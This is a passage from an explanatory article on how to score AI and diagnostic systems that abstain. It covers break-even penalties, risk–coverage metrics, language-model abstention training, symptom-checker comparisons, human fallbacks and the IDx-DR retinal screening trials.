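| 2 | −35 | −54 | −18 | **0** |
| 3 | −65 | −129 | −65 | **0** |

The full network is best if w is below 0.71, the six-finding version is best if w is between 0.71 and 1.62, and giving no answer is best if w is higher. The emergency service only has to decide which of these ranges w falls in. For example, it would choose the six-finding version whether w is 1.0 or 1.4.

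If one system gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it scores higher at every penalty, so the two can be ranked without knowing how harmful a wrong answer is. Otherwise, the ranking may depend on the penalty. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when wrong answers weren't penalized and −2.36 at a penalty of 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 at a penalty of 20.

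*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) condenses such a plot into one number to evaluate methods for estimating a language model's confidence. It applies the break-even rule at every t from 0 to 1, compares the results with the best and worst possible decisions, and takes the area under the resulting curve. One number is convenient for ranking methods, but it still depends on a choice about w, which is now less visible. Because every t has equal weight, all penalties above 1 share half of the range, from 0.5 to 1. If the penalty for an error in a particular use is certain to be at least three times the gain from a correct answer, three quarters of the curve is irrelevant. The paper also reports separate areas for low, medium and high values of t, which helps with this problem.

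### When the cost differs from case to case

Using a single w counts all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up acronym, which does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A benchmark could deal with this by stating a different target in each question, if someone can set the targets.

For the triage robot, we can also use the counts from Rusiecki and colleagues to calculate a separate break-even penalty for the labels that the network added to each finding.

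| Finding | Added correct | Added wrong | Worth adding if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Respiratory distress | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Head injury | 15 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Torso injury | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Leg injury | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Arm injury | 5 | 0 | no limit |
| Eyes | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Speech | 4 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Movement | 8 | 11 | 0.7 |

The limit for severe bleeding is based on only seven added labels. Six were correct, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 42% to nearly 100%, and the true limit could be below 1.

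The limit of 6 also applies only to the added labels. A medic receives them together with the detectors' own labels, half of which were wrong for severe bleeding. At w = 3, the network raises the score for severe bleeding from −12 to −9, which is still worse than leaving the field blank for everyone.

Penalties can also differ between errors on the same finding. Suppose missing a case of severe bleeding loses 9 points and a false alarm loses 1. The break-even confidence is then 0.9 for the label "absent" and 0.5 for "present". The system should report bleeding if its probability is above 50%, report no bleeding if it is below 10%, and leave the field blank in between.

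The value of a blank may also depend on what the system withheld. Subramani and colleagues allow for this by assigning a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the answer is right and whether the system releases it. The rule then depends on two differences. Let A be the gain from releasing a right answer instead of withholding it, and B the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of releasing it:

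t = B / (A + B)

With the scores used so far, A is 1 and B is w.

### When the system misjudges its own chances

The break-even rule relies on the system's confidence matching how often it is right. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. At w = 3 it will answer, because 90% is above the break-even point of 75%, but it will lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

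Good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, is necessary for the break-even rule but not sufficient. Subramani and colleagues describe an estimator for a model that is right half the time. It assigns 50% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The system would answer everything if t were below 0.5 and nothing if t were above it.

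Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to improve the estimates. They used Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and trained a separate selector to judge from a question and a candidate answer whether the answer was right. They trained the selector on 8,000 candidate answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used another 500 questions to convert its output into probabilities. They released an answer only if its probability of being right was above t. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the original model's judgement of its answers.

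They tested both on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. A correct answer adds 1 − t to the score and a wrong one subtracts t.

| Questions | t | Method | Attempt rate | Accuracy among attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | Model's own judgement | 40.2% | 77.0% | 0.048 |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | Selector | 40.9% | 83.8% | 0.077 |
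| TriviaQA | 0.85 | Model's own judgement | 0.1% | 100% | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | Selector | 20.9% | 88.7% | 0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | Model's own judgement | 21.2% | 36.8% | −0.060 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | Selector | 14.7% | 54.3% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | Model's own judgement | 0.2% | 0% | −0.002 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | Selector | 4.3% | 66.2% | −0.008 |

The selector clearly helped on TriviaQA. At the stricter target, the model released only two answers out of 2,000 when it relied on its own judgement, while the selector released about 400 and still kept accuracy above t. On NQ-Open at t = 0.65, the answers the selector released were more often correct than those the original model released, but only 54% were right. The average score was negative because this was below 65%, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher.

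The selector had learned its probabilities on one kind of question, and they were too high for another. Moon found the same problem with the small open models. An external threshold adjusted on TriviaQA and applied to the PopQA question set at t = 0.75 also scored lower than giving no answers would have. A threshold adjusted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA withheld too many answers but did no harm.

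Part of the shortfall on NQ-Open may come from the grading program, which marked an answer wrong unless it matched a listed one. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero. The selector may therefore be about as good as silence on NQ-Open, but the study doesn't show that it is better.

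The team also trained the answering model itself with penalties, but the results were inconclusive. They identify one difficulty with this kind of training, which compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every response is an answer, changing t lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn from the penalty only when it abstains in some of its responses.

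A model can't withhold its wrong answers if it has no internal sign that distinguishes them from correct ones, so better training may not be enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models often lack such a sign, citing factual errors that they make with high internal confidence.

Overconfidence does not distort the score, however, because an evaluator calculates it from the right and wrong answers without using the system's stated confidence. An overconfident system answers too often, so its accuracy falls below t and its score drops below zero, as happened on NQ-Open. The evaluator can't assume that a positive score on one set of questions will carry over to another.

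## Comparing systems that answer different shares of the cases

Accuracy on attempted cases is a fair way to compare two systems only if they attempted similar cases, because a system that skips hard cases is scored on an easier set. Suppose two systems face the same 100 cases, half easy and half hard. The thorough system answers all 100, while the cautious one answers all 50 easy cases but only ten of the hard ones.

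| | Easy cases: right / answered | Hard cases: right / answered | Accuracy among attempts | Overall correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 48 / 50 (96%) | 30 / 50 (60%) | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious | 45 / 50 (90%) | 5 / 10 (50%) | 83% | 50% |

The thorough system does better than the cautious one on both easy and hard cases, yet its accuracy among attempts is lower. This is because half of its answers were to hard cases, compared with a sixth of the cautious system's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall correct rate ranks the thorough system first, but it would have done so even if all 60 of the cautious system's answers had been correct.

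One remedy is to score both systems on the same mix of easy and hard cases. If each kind gets half the weight, the cautious system scores 70%, eight points below the other. But someone has to sort the cases by difficulty first, and the ten hard cases that the cautious system answered have to be typical of all 50. If it answered the ten easiest of those 50, its 70% is still too high.

### Symptom-checker apps

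Symptom checkers are apps that ask users about their symptoms, suggest possible conditions and often advise how urgently to see a doctor. *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of them on 200 written patient descriptions, about a third of which came from real calls to a British health line. Doctors typed the descriptions into the apps in late 2019, so the results are weak evidence about today's products. They still illustrate well the problem of comparing systems that answer different shares of the cases, because the apps differed so much in how many patients they would assess.

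An app's answer counted as correct if the right condition was among its first three suggestions. The study's headline figures divide the number of correct answers by all 200 descriptions, while the last column divides it by the number of descriptions the app assessed.

| App | Share assessed | Right, of all 200 | Right, of those assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
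| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

Babylon gave no suggestions for 97 of the 200 patients. It ranks sixth when all 200 are counted and second, at 62%, when only the other 103 are counted. The apps gave no suggestions when a patient was too young, too old or pregnant, or when the condition was not in the app's model. Those patients aren't necessarily harder to diagnose, so it is unclear whether leaving them out inflates Babylon's score.

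In the best case, if Babylon had been right about all 97 patients it skipped, it would have reached 80.5%, above Ada. To match Ada's 141 correct results, it would have needed to be right about 77 of the 97, or 79%, well above the 62% it achieved on the patients it accepted. None of the other six apps could have matched Ada even if they had been right about every case they skipped.

All but one of the team listed Ada Health, which makes the top-scoring app, as their affiliation. They took precautions, such as having outside doctors enter the cases and judge the suggestions without knowing which app had made them. But two Ada employees helped write the case descriptions, and an app does well in such a test if the descriptions suit it.

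For urgency advice, the same study changes the denominator and scores each app only on the descriptions for which it gave any advice. Symptomate ranks first, with "safe" advice for 97.8% of them, just ahead of Ada with 97.0%. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know how many descriptions got no advice from each app.

Other tests of symptom checkers have similar gaps. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, tested 27 diagnostic checkers on 48 conditions. Testing every checker on every condition would have produced 1,296 tests, but the paper reports 1,170, so about a tenth are missing and the checkers were not all tested on the same cases. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* gave each app a point for a correct diagnosis and nothing otherwise, so a missing answer scored the same as a wrong one.

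An evaluator's choice of cases can also make a test harder. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used real cases in which the first triage had been wrong and the error had been reported to the authorities. The symptom checker got 91% of them right. This result isn't comparable with the 47% to 62% that the paper cites for laypeople in earlier studies, because the laypeople judged different cases. Cases that misled a professional were probably harder than average, though a case that misleads a nurse on the telephone may not mislead software.

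Using trained testers probably also inflates the apps' scores. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* points out that real patients describe their complaints less reliably than someone copying from a prepared text.

### Error rate against attempt rate

If a system gives a confidence level with every answer, an evaluator can see how it would perform at any attempt rate. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts only the first, then the first two, and so on, and calculates the error rate among the accepted answers each time. Each step lowers the confidence threshold slightly. A plot of these error rates against the attempt rate is called a risk–coverage curve.

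A useful confidence score puts most errors near the end of the list, so the curve starts low and rises. If the score is no better than random, the curve is roughly flat, and answering less often doesn't improve accuracy.

Suppose two systems, F and G, each answer the same ten cases and get three wrong. F's errors are its most confident answer and its two least confident ones. G's errors are its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident answers.

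| Answers accepted | F: errors among accepted | F: errors among all ten | G: errors among accepted | G: errors among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 33% | 20% |
| 7 | 14% | 10% | 43% | 30% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 10% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 9 | 22% | 20% | 33% | 30% |
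| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average | **32.4%** | **13%** | **19.7%** | **15%** |

The averages in the last row are the areas under the curves. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate among accepted answers, and G does much better on it. Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised curve (AUGRC), which is the average wrong-output rate, and F does slightly better on it.

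The two areas disagree because they give different weights to a confident error. With N cases, an error in place k of the confidence order adds this much to each area:

AURC: (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

AUGRC: (N − k + 1) / N²

Traub and colleagues print the second formula with −1, but adding up the terms gives +1. In the ten-case example, F's most confident answer adds 29.3 of F's 32.4 points of AURC, but only 10 of its 13 points of AUGRC. With 1,000 cases ranked by confidence, an error in the most confident answer counts about 11 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

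AUGRC can also be calculated by counting. Call a pair misordered if the system was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. With E errors,

AUGRC = (misordered pairs + E(E + 1)/2) / N²

F has seven misordered pairs and G has nine. Both have three errors, so F scores (7 + 6)/100 and G scores (9 + 6)/100. Making fewer errors or sorting answers better, with the other unchanged, therefore always lowers a system's AUGRC. AURC doesn't have this property, which is Traub and colleagues' main complaint about it. F has the same number of errors as G and fewer misordered pairs, but its AURC is worse.

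One study compared 13 methods of estimating confidence on six sets of images. On five of the six, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which methods ranked in the top three. The rankings under each measure were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the differences come from the measures and not from chance.

For example, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and sorted its answers better, but had a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, which were among the most confident 27% of its answers, were enough to put it behind. On inspection, many of the photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label. A system's AURC can therefore be much worse because the system disagreed with an incorrect label.

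That is a good reason to prefer AUGRC when the labels are unreliable. When they are reliable, a heavy penalty for confident errors has some merit, because no reasonable threshold would stop those errors from reaching the user. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident 30% of answers should prefer G, which makes no mistakes in that range. This advantage barely affects AUGRC, because the wrong-output rate is always small when a system answers few cases.

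Both areas average over every possible attempt rate, including rates at which nobody would run the system. In the example, G is better if the user accepts up to four answers, and F is better from six to nine. A user who knows the intended range should compare the curves over that range, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial area for this purpose.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used AURC to compare language models before and after training for accuracy. Training lowered, and so improved, the AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence estimate. In many of these, the confidence scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers had improved enough to make up for it. A lower AURC therefore doesn't prove that a system has become better at choosing when to give no answer.

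### Matching the attempt rate

Drawing a curve requires an answer and a confidence for every case, and many systems provide neither. Chiron's detectors passed along labels without confidences, and a model trained to reply "I don't know" itself determines which cases get that reply. Such a system has one attempt rate and one error rate, which give a single point instead of a curve.

Condessa and colleagues show that two systems can be ranked whatever the penalty if they tie on the number of blanks, correct answers or errors. If they leave the same number of cases blank, for example, the one with more correct answers is better. In the first section, systems B, D and E each tied with system A in one of these ways.

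The systems usually differ on all three measures. But if at least one has an adjustable threshold, an evaluator can set it so that the systems leave the same number of cases unanswered. Zhang and colleagues did this to find out whether training a model to abstain works better than discarding its least confident answers. They tested all nine combinations of three open models and three sets of factual questions. If a trained model answered 727 of 1,000 questions, they kept the comparison model's 727 most confident answers.

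The table gives the error rate among attempts, averaged over the nine combinations. The attempt rates are matched within each row but differ between rows, so only comparisons along a row are fair.

| Abstention training | Trained model | Starting model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
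| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Two of the three training methods did worse than a threshold on the untrained model, and the third, TruthRL, did about four points better. The threshold in that column used semantic entropy, a method in which the model answers the same question ten more times and disagreement between the answers counts as low confidence.

### Answering better or withholding better

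At a fixed attempt rate, a system can have fewer errors for two reasons. Its answers may have improved, or it may be better at picking which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following each question from the starting model to the finished system:

errors left = errors at the start − (errors corrected − new errors) − errors withheld

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers gives the error rate among attempts. In the published results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, converted from percentages to counts per 1,000 questions, both systems answer 727 and withhold answers to 273.

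| Per 1,000 questions | Starting model with a threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 398 | 398 |
| Errors corrected minus new errors | 0 | 45 |
| Errors withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Errors left | 161 | 118 |
| Error rate among attempts | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The model trained with TruthRL, a method for teaching models when to abstain, ended with 43 fewer errors. Better answers reduced errors by 45, while its choice of which questions to decline added two.

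On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the starting model would have got wrong. A threshold based on semantic entropy did equally well, at 84.6%. With a cruder confidence estimate, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, the figure was only 59.5%. Comparing TruthRL with the cruder estimate alone would have greatly overstated the benefit of the training for abstaining.

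This result led the team to train models only for accuracy and then apply a confidence threshold, the method shown in the last column of the earlier table. The confidence came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the answer is right. Compared with three versions of TruthRL, this method had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage was about five points on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models.

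The arithmetic of the split is exact, but the split can misclassify abstentions. TruthRL gives no answer when it abstains, so the split classifies each abstention by what the starting model would have answered. If training taught the model a fact and it still declined the question, the split counts the abstention as a good decision even though the model could have answered correctly.

Two systems with the same attempt rate can also answer different cases. Each chooses its own 727 questions, which is fair when that choice is part of the skill being tested but would be unfair if one system's blanks came from a broken camera. To handle malformed outputs, which aren't a choice, Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions on which every method had produced a usable output. Most of the malformed outputs came from the untrained models, so counting them as errors would have made the team's own approach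 look better.

### Credit for withholding a would-be error

Condessa and colleagues propose a score that looks directly at the decision to answer or abstain. Their classification quality is the share of cases in which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one:

classification quality = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all cases

System A from the first section gave 48 right answers and withheld 25 wrong ones out of 100 cases, so it scores 73%. Abstaining raised its score by ten points, from the 63% it would have scored by answering every case. The score can be used to compare systems with different attempt rates, and withholding answers at random raises it only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

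It does reward a system for having wrong answers to withhold. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives an example with two systems that answer the same 60 of 100 cases. Both are right on all 50 easier cases. On the 50 harder cases, the stronger system is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%, and each answers only ten of them.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Classification quality | Accuracy if it answered everything |
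|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | 58 | 8 | 66% | 90% |
| Weaker system | 56 | 16 | 72% | 80% |

The weaker system gets the higher quality score even though it is no better at diagnosing anything. That is reasonable as a judgment of when each system chose to answer, since the stronger system withheld 32 correct answers and the weaker one only 24. But the score is a bad basis for choosing which system to buy, because a system whose diagnoses are always wrong would score 100% if it never answered.

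The formula also requires the answer the system would have given, and when a failed sensor causes a blank, there is no such answer. The score for Chiron's robots can therefore only be given as a range, with the same limits as the best and worst cases for the overall correct rate. The ranges with and without the network overlap, so either setup could have the higher score, depending on what is assumed about the missing answers.

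The problem is milder for language models trained to abstain, because an evaluator can ask again and insist on a guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with two OpenAI models. However, the new instruction may change how the model approaches the question. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a threshold to TruthRL, but this could only make it answer fewer questions, because they had no answers to recover for the ones it had declined.

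### Estimating the answers nobody saw

Sometimes a system has hidden answers for the cases where it abstains, but the evaluator can't see them. Choe and colleagues imagine a company that offers a free image classifier that abstains on some pictures and a paid version that doesn't. A customer wants to use the free version to predict how good the paid one is. Hidden answers also matter for safety if they serve as a backup. When a car's software hands control to a driver who isn't paying attention, the software still needs a reasonable answer of its own.

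The counterfactual score is the average score a system would have had if it could not abstain. The last column of the table above gives this score for two systems whose hidden answers are known. When the hidden answers aren't known, the basic way to estimate the score is to let each answered case stand in for similar cases that the system skipped. The stronger system answered ten of its 50 harder cases, or one in five, and got eight right. Counting each answered case five times gives 40 right out of 50. Adding the 50 easier cases gives an estimated score of 90%.

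Real cases don't come in two neat groups, so the method fits two statistical models. One predicts the score m that the system would get on a case with given features, and the other predicts the probability a that it abstains on such a case. If the system answered and its actual score was s, the case contributes

m + (s − m) / (1 − a)

If the system abstained, the case contributes only m, its predicted score. The second term corrects errors in m. Suppose someone wrongly sets m at 0.7 for the 50 harder cases but has the right abstention probability, 0.8. The m terms add up to 35 points. The system answered ten of the cases and scored eight points instead of the predicted seven. Dividing that one-point difference by 0.2, the probability of answering, adds five points, for a total of 40. The total would also be 40 if m were right and the abstention probability wrong, which is why statisticians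 call this method doubly robust.

In a simulation with 2,000 cases, two systems were correct on 86% and 81% of the cases they attempted. Without abstention, their accuracy would have been 86% and 74%, so the usual measure understated the gap by more than half. With flexible statistical models, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap missed the true value in about 5% of 1,000 repetitions, as they should. With simple linear models, they missed it every time, which shows that double robustness gives no protection when both models are wrong.

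One of the method's two assumptions is that, among cases with the same features, whether the system abstains is unrelated to whether it would have been right. This holds if the test cases were not in the system's training data, because the system then has no access to the correct answers. The assumption may fail for a public benchmark that the developers trained on.

The other assumption, that every kind of case has some chance of getting an answer, is much harder to meet. A system that applies Chow's rule rejects every case below the threshold, so the evaluator never sees its answers to those cases and can't tell how good they would have been. In one experiment with fixed thresholds, Choe and colleagues still estimated the difference between two systems correctly, but they attributed this to the systems happening to abstain on similar pictures and to score about equally well on them.

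One proposal is for regulators to require suppliers to reveal the answer the system withheld in a small, randomly chosen share of abstentions. The proposal cites a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which in 16 incidents had switched off and handed control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A measure that covers only the time when the software was in charge would miss those crashes. The rule would place little burden on suppliers, since an evaluator could see the revealed answers without any patient or driver having to rely on them.

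Even such a rule would not help with a casualty the robots never found, because the evaluator would have no sensor readings to base a prediction on.

### No errors in ten attempts

A system that answers rarely also leaves less evidence about itself. Suppose it makes ten attempts and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 26%, the chance of ten right answers in a row would be

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

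so a clean record of ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a system that is wrong about a quarter of the time. The table shows how slowly this improves.

| Attempts, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits are one-sided. The two-sided intervals used elsewhere in this article are wider and would give a limit of 31% for ten attempts. For more than about 30 attempts, the one-sided limit is close to three divided by the number of attempts.

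How precisely a system's error rate can be estimated depends on how many cases it attempts, not how many it is given. A system that answers every case needs at least 59 cases to show that its error rate is below 5%, while one that answers 5% of cases needs about 1,200. Both figures assume no errors, and a single error would raise them. Systems A and C in the first section both had 80% accuracy among attempts, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 89% for A, which got 48 of 60 right, and from 28% to 99% for C, which got four of five right.

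The left end of a risk–coverage curve depends on the system's few most confident answers, and the first point, which is based on one answer, is always 0% or 100%. AURC gives that point as much weight as the point based on all the answers. In the ten-case example, swapping F's first two answers, so that its confident error came second instead of first, would lower its AURC from 32.4% to 22.4% and its AUGRC from 13% to 12%.

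## What happens to the patient the system did not assess

If a robot fails to assess a casualty, a medic may examine that person a minute later, or nobody may come for hours. The count table shows the same blank in both cases. The harm depends on the fallback, which is whatever happens to a case after the system gives no output. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that a fallback may be a human expert or an automated default, and that research on handing cases over usually assumes a human expert.

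Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are emergencies. It gives no output for 200 patients, including 40 of the emergencies. Doctors recognise nine in ten of the emergencies they examine. This table compares four ways of handling those 200 patients.

| Fallback | Emergencies missed | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor takes over in time | 4 | 200 prompt examinations |
| Staff treat the patient as urgent | 0 | 200 urgent places, 160 for patients who don't need one |
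| The patient waits | up to 40, depending on the wait | 200 later examinations |
| Staff read the blank as "nothing wrong" | 40 | none |

The fallback that takes no staff time is also the most dangerous. Treating every unassessed patient as urgent is safest for the 40 emergency patients among them, but not necessarily for the other 60. If the AI labelled all its other cases correctly, the urgent queue grows from 60 people to 260, and a patient whose emergency the AI recognised may have to wait behind someone with a sprained wrist.

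A hospital can also plan for a doctor to promptly see each patient the system did not assess, but have too few doctors to do so. At ten minutes each, 200 examinations take 33 hours, so with a single doctor on duty, most of these patients will wait.

### The combined accuracy of AI and doctor

When doctors take the cases the AI leaves, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

attempt rate × AI's accuracy among attempts + (1 − attempt rate) × doctors' accuracy on the remaining cases

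Suppose an AI answers 70% of cases and gets 95% of those right. Doctors take the other 30%, which are harder, and get 60% of them right:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 66.5% + 18% = 84.5%

Doctors working alone get 85% of all cases right, so the AI has added no accuracy. It was right on 95% of the cases it assessed, but those were the easier ones. If the doctors working alone also got 60% of the harder cases right, they must have got 95.7% of the easier cases right to reach 85% overall. The AI's 95% should be compared with that 95.7%, not with the 85%.

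A hospital that overlooked this might assume that its doctors would be right on 85% of the remaining cases too, and expect a total of 92%. The actual total would be lower, but the AI could still be worth having because it leaves the doctors with 70% fewer cases. If they used the time saved to raise their accuracy on the hard cases from 60% to 70%, the total would be 87.5%.

The formula also gives a rule for when the AI should answer. If a case scores 1 when the patient ends up with the right assessment and 0 otherwise, a blank is worth h, the doctor's chance of getting that case right. The break-even confidence is therefore also h, and the AI should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the doctor. An AI that is 65% sure should answer if the doctor would be right 60% of the time, and should leave a blank if the doctor would be right 90% of the time. If nobody will look at the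 patient, h is 0, and by this score even a poor guess is better than a blank.

The rule leaves out the doctor's time and treats all errors alike. "Learning to defer", a method of training software to decide which cases to hand over, can account for both by adding a penalty for each error and each handover. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) lets the software choose among three routes for each medical image: the AI decides alone, a doctor decides with the AI's guidance, or a doctor decides without it. The last route is useful because a doctor may follow wrong guidance.

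### How people respond to a withheld answer

Evaluators often estimate the doctors' part of the formula from doctors who worked without AI. They assume that a doctor who knows the AI has declined a case will treat it as those doctors would. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians who care for hospital patients.

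The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, need different treatments, and a patient can have several of them at once or none. Each clinician decided on three cases without AI, then six with it. The team chose at random whether they saw all the AI's predictions or a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. To imitate an imperfect filter, the team also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld.

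The table covers only the predictions that the filter selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

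The clinicians apparently took silence as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm before continuing that the AI might or might not believe the patient had it. Or the displayed predictions may have drawn their attention to those conditions and away from the others. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by only 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

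The experiment has weaknesses. It was an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The filter also used the true diagnoses, which no real filter has. Still, in the worked example, a seven-point fall in doctors' accuracy on the hard cases, from 60% to 53%, would lower total accuracy from 84.5% to 82.4%, well below what the doctors achieve alone.

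In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either all of the AI's input on a case or none of it. Withholding the input reduced the harm from a bad AI. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw predictions for some conditions next to blanks for others. A casualty report with three of its nine fields filled in is much more like what those clinicians saw.

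Blanks can also change how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise selectively, and received no advice on some decisions, which the team had picked at random. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of it from the selective adviser, while people who did not tended to accept less. The team's explanation is that confident users find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and decisions without advice give them a break from this. The experiment did not test medical decisions, but it suggests that the same pattern of blanks could make a senior doctor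 more receptive to a system and a trainee less so.

### The trial of a retinal screening system

Eye screening offers the best evidence on fallbacks because developers have tested AI systems on real patients and reported the cases where the systems gave no answer. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Photographs of the retina can reveal this damage early, when treatment can prevent most of the resulting blindness.

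In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, software that decides without a doctor whether a patient has more than mild disease. Based on this trial, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with four hours of training photographed both eyes, and the software checked the picture quality. If it rejected the pictures, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. Specialists graded separate, more detailed images of 852 patients to provide the reference standard. The software gave a result for 819 of these patients, or 96.1%. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was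 90.7%, after adjustment for how the team had recruited patients.

The attempt rate was high partly because of the efforts of the people operating the camera. Almost a quarter of the patients needed the eye drops before the software gave a result, and only 65% completed the procedure at the first attempt.

Of the 33 patients whose pictures remained unreadable, ten had more than mild disease. Abràmoff and colleagues don't say whether a clinic should refer such patients to an eye doctor. That choice didn't affect the trial's results, because specialists graded everyone's images anyway, but the raw counts show that it would make a difference in a clinic.

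| Fallback for the 33 unreadable patients | Referred, of 208 with the disease | Referred, of 644 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Send them home | 173 (83%) | 65 (10%) |
| Refer them | 183 (88%) | 88 (14%) |

The 83% is also the sensitivity under intention to diagnose, which counts a blank as a miss. With referral as the fallback, the ten sick patients are all referred, but there are 23 unnecessary visits. Although only 4% of patients are unreadable, the choice of fallback changes the share of sick patients referred by five percentage points.

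### Retinal screening outside the trial

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the same software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% got a result. The operators couldn't take usable pictures for 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the pictures for another 26.1%.

The main reason is probably that the German team did not use the trial's safeguards. They wanted to imitate a busy clinic without an eye doctor, so they used no eye drops, which can in rare cases set off acute glaucoma, and allowed no new pictures after the software rejected a set. Practice also mattered. A medical student's share of rejected pictures fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

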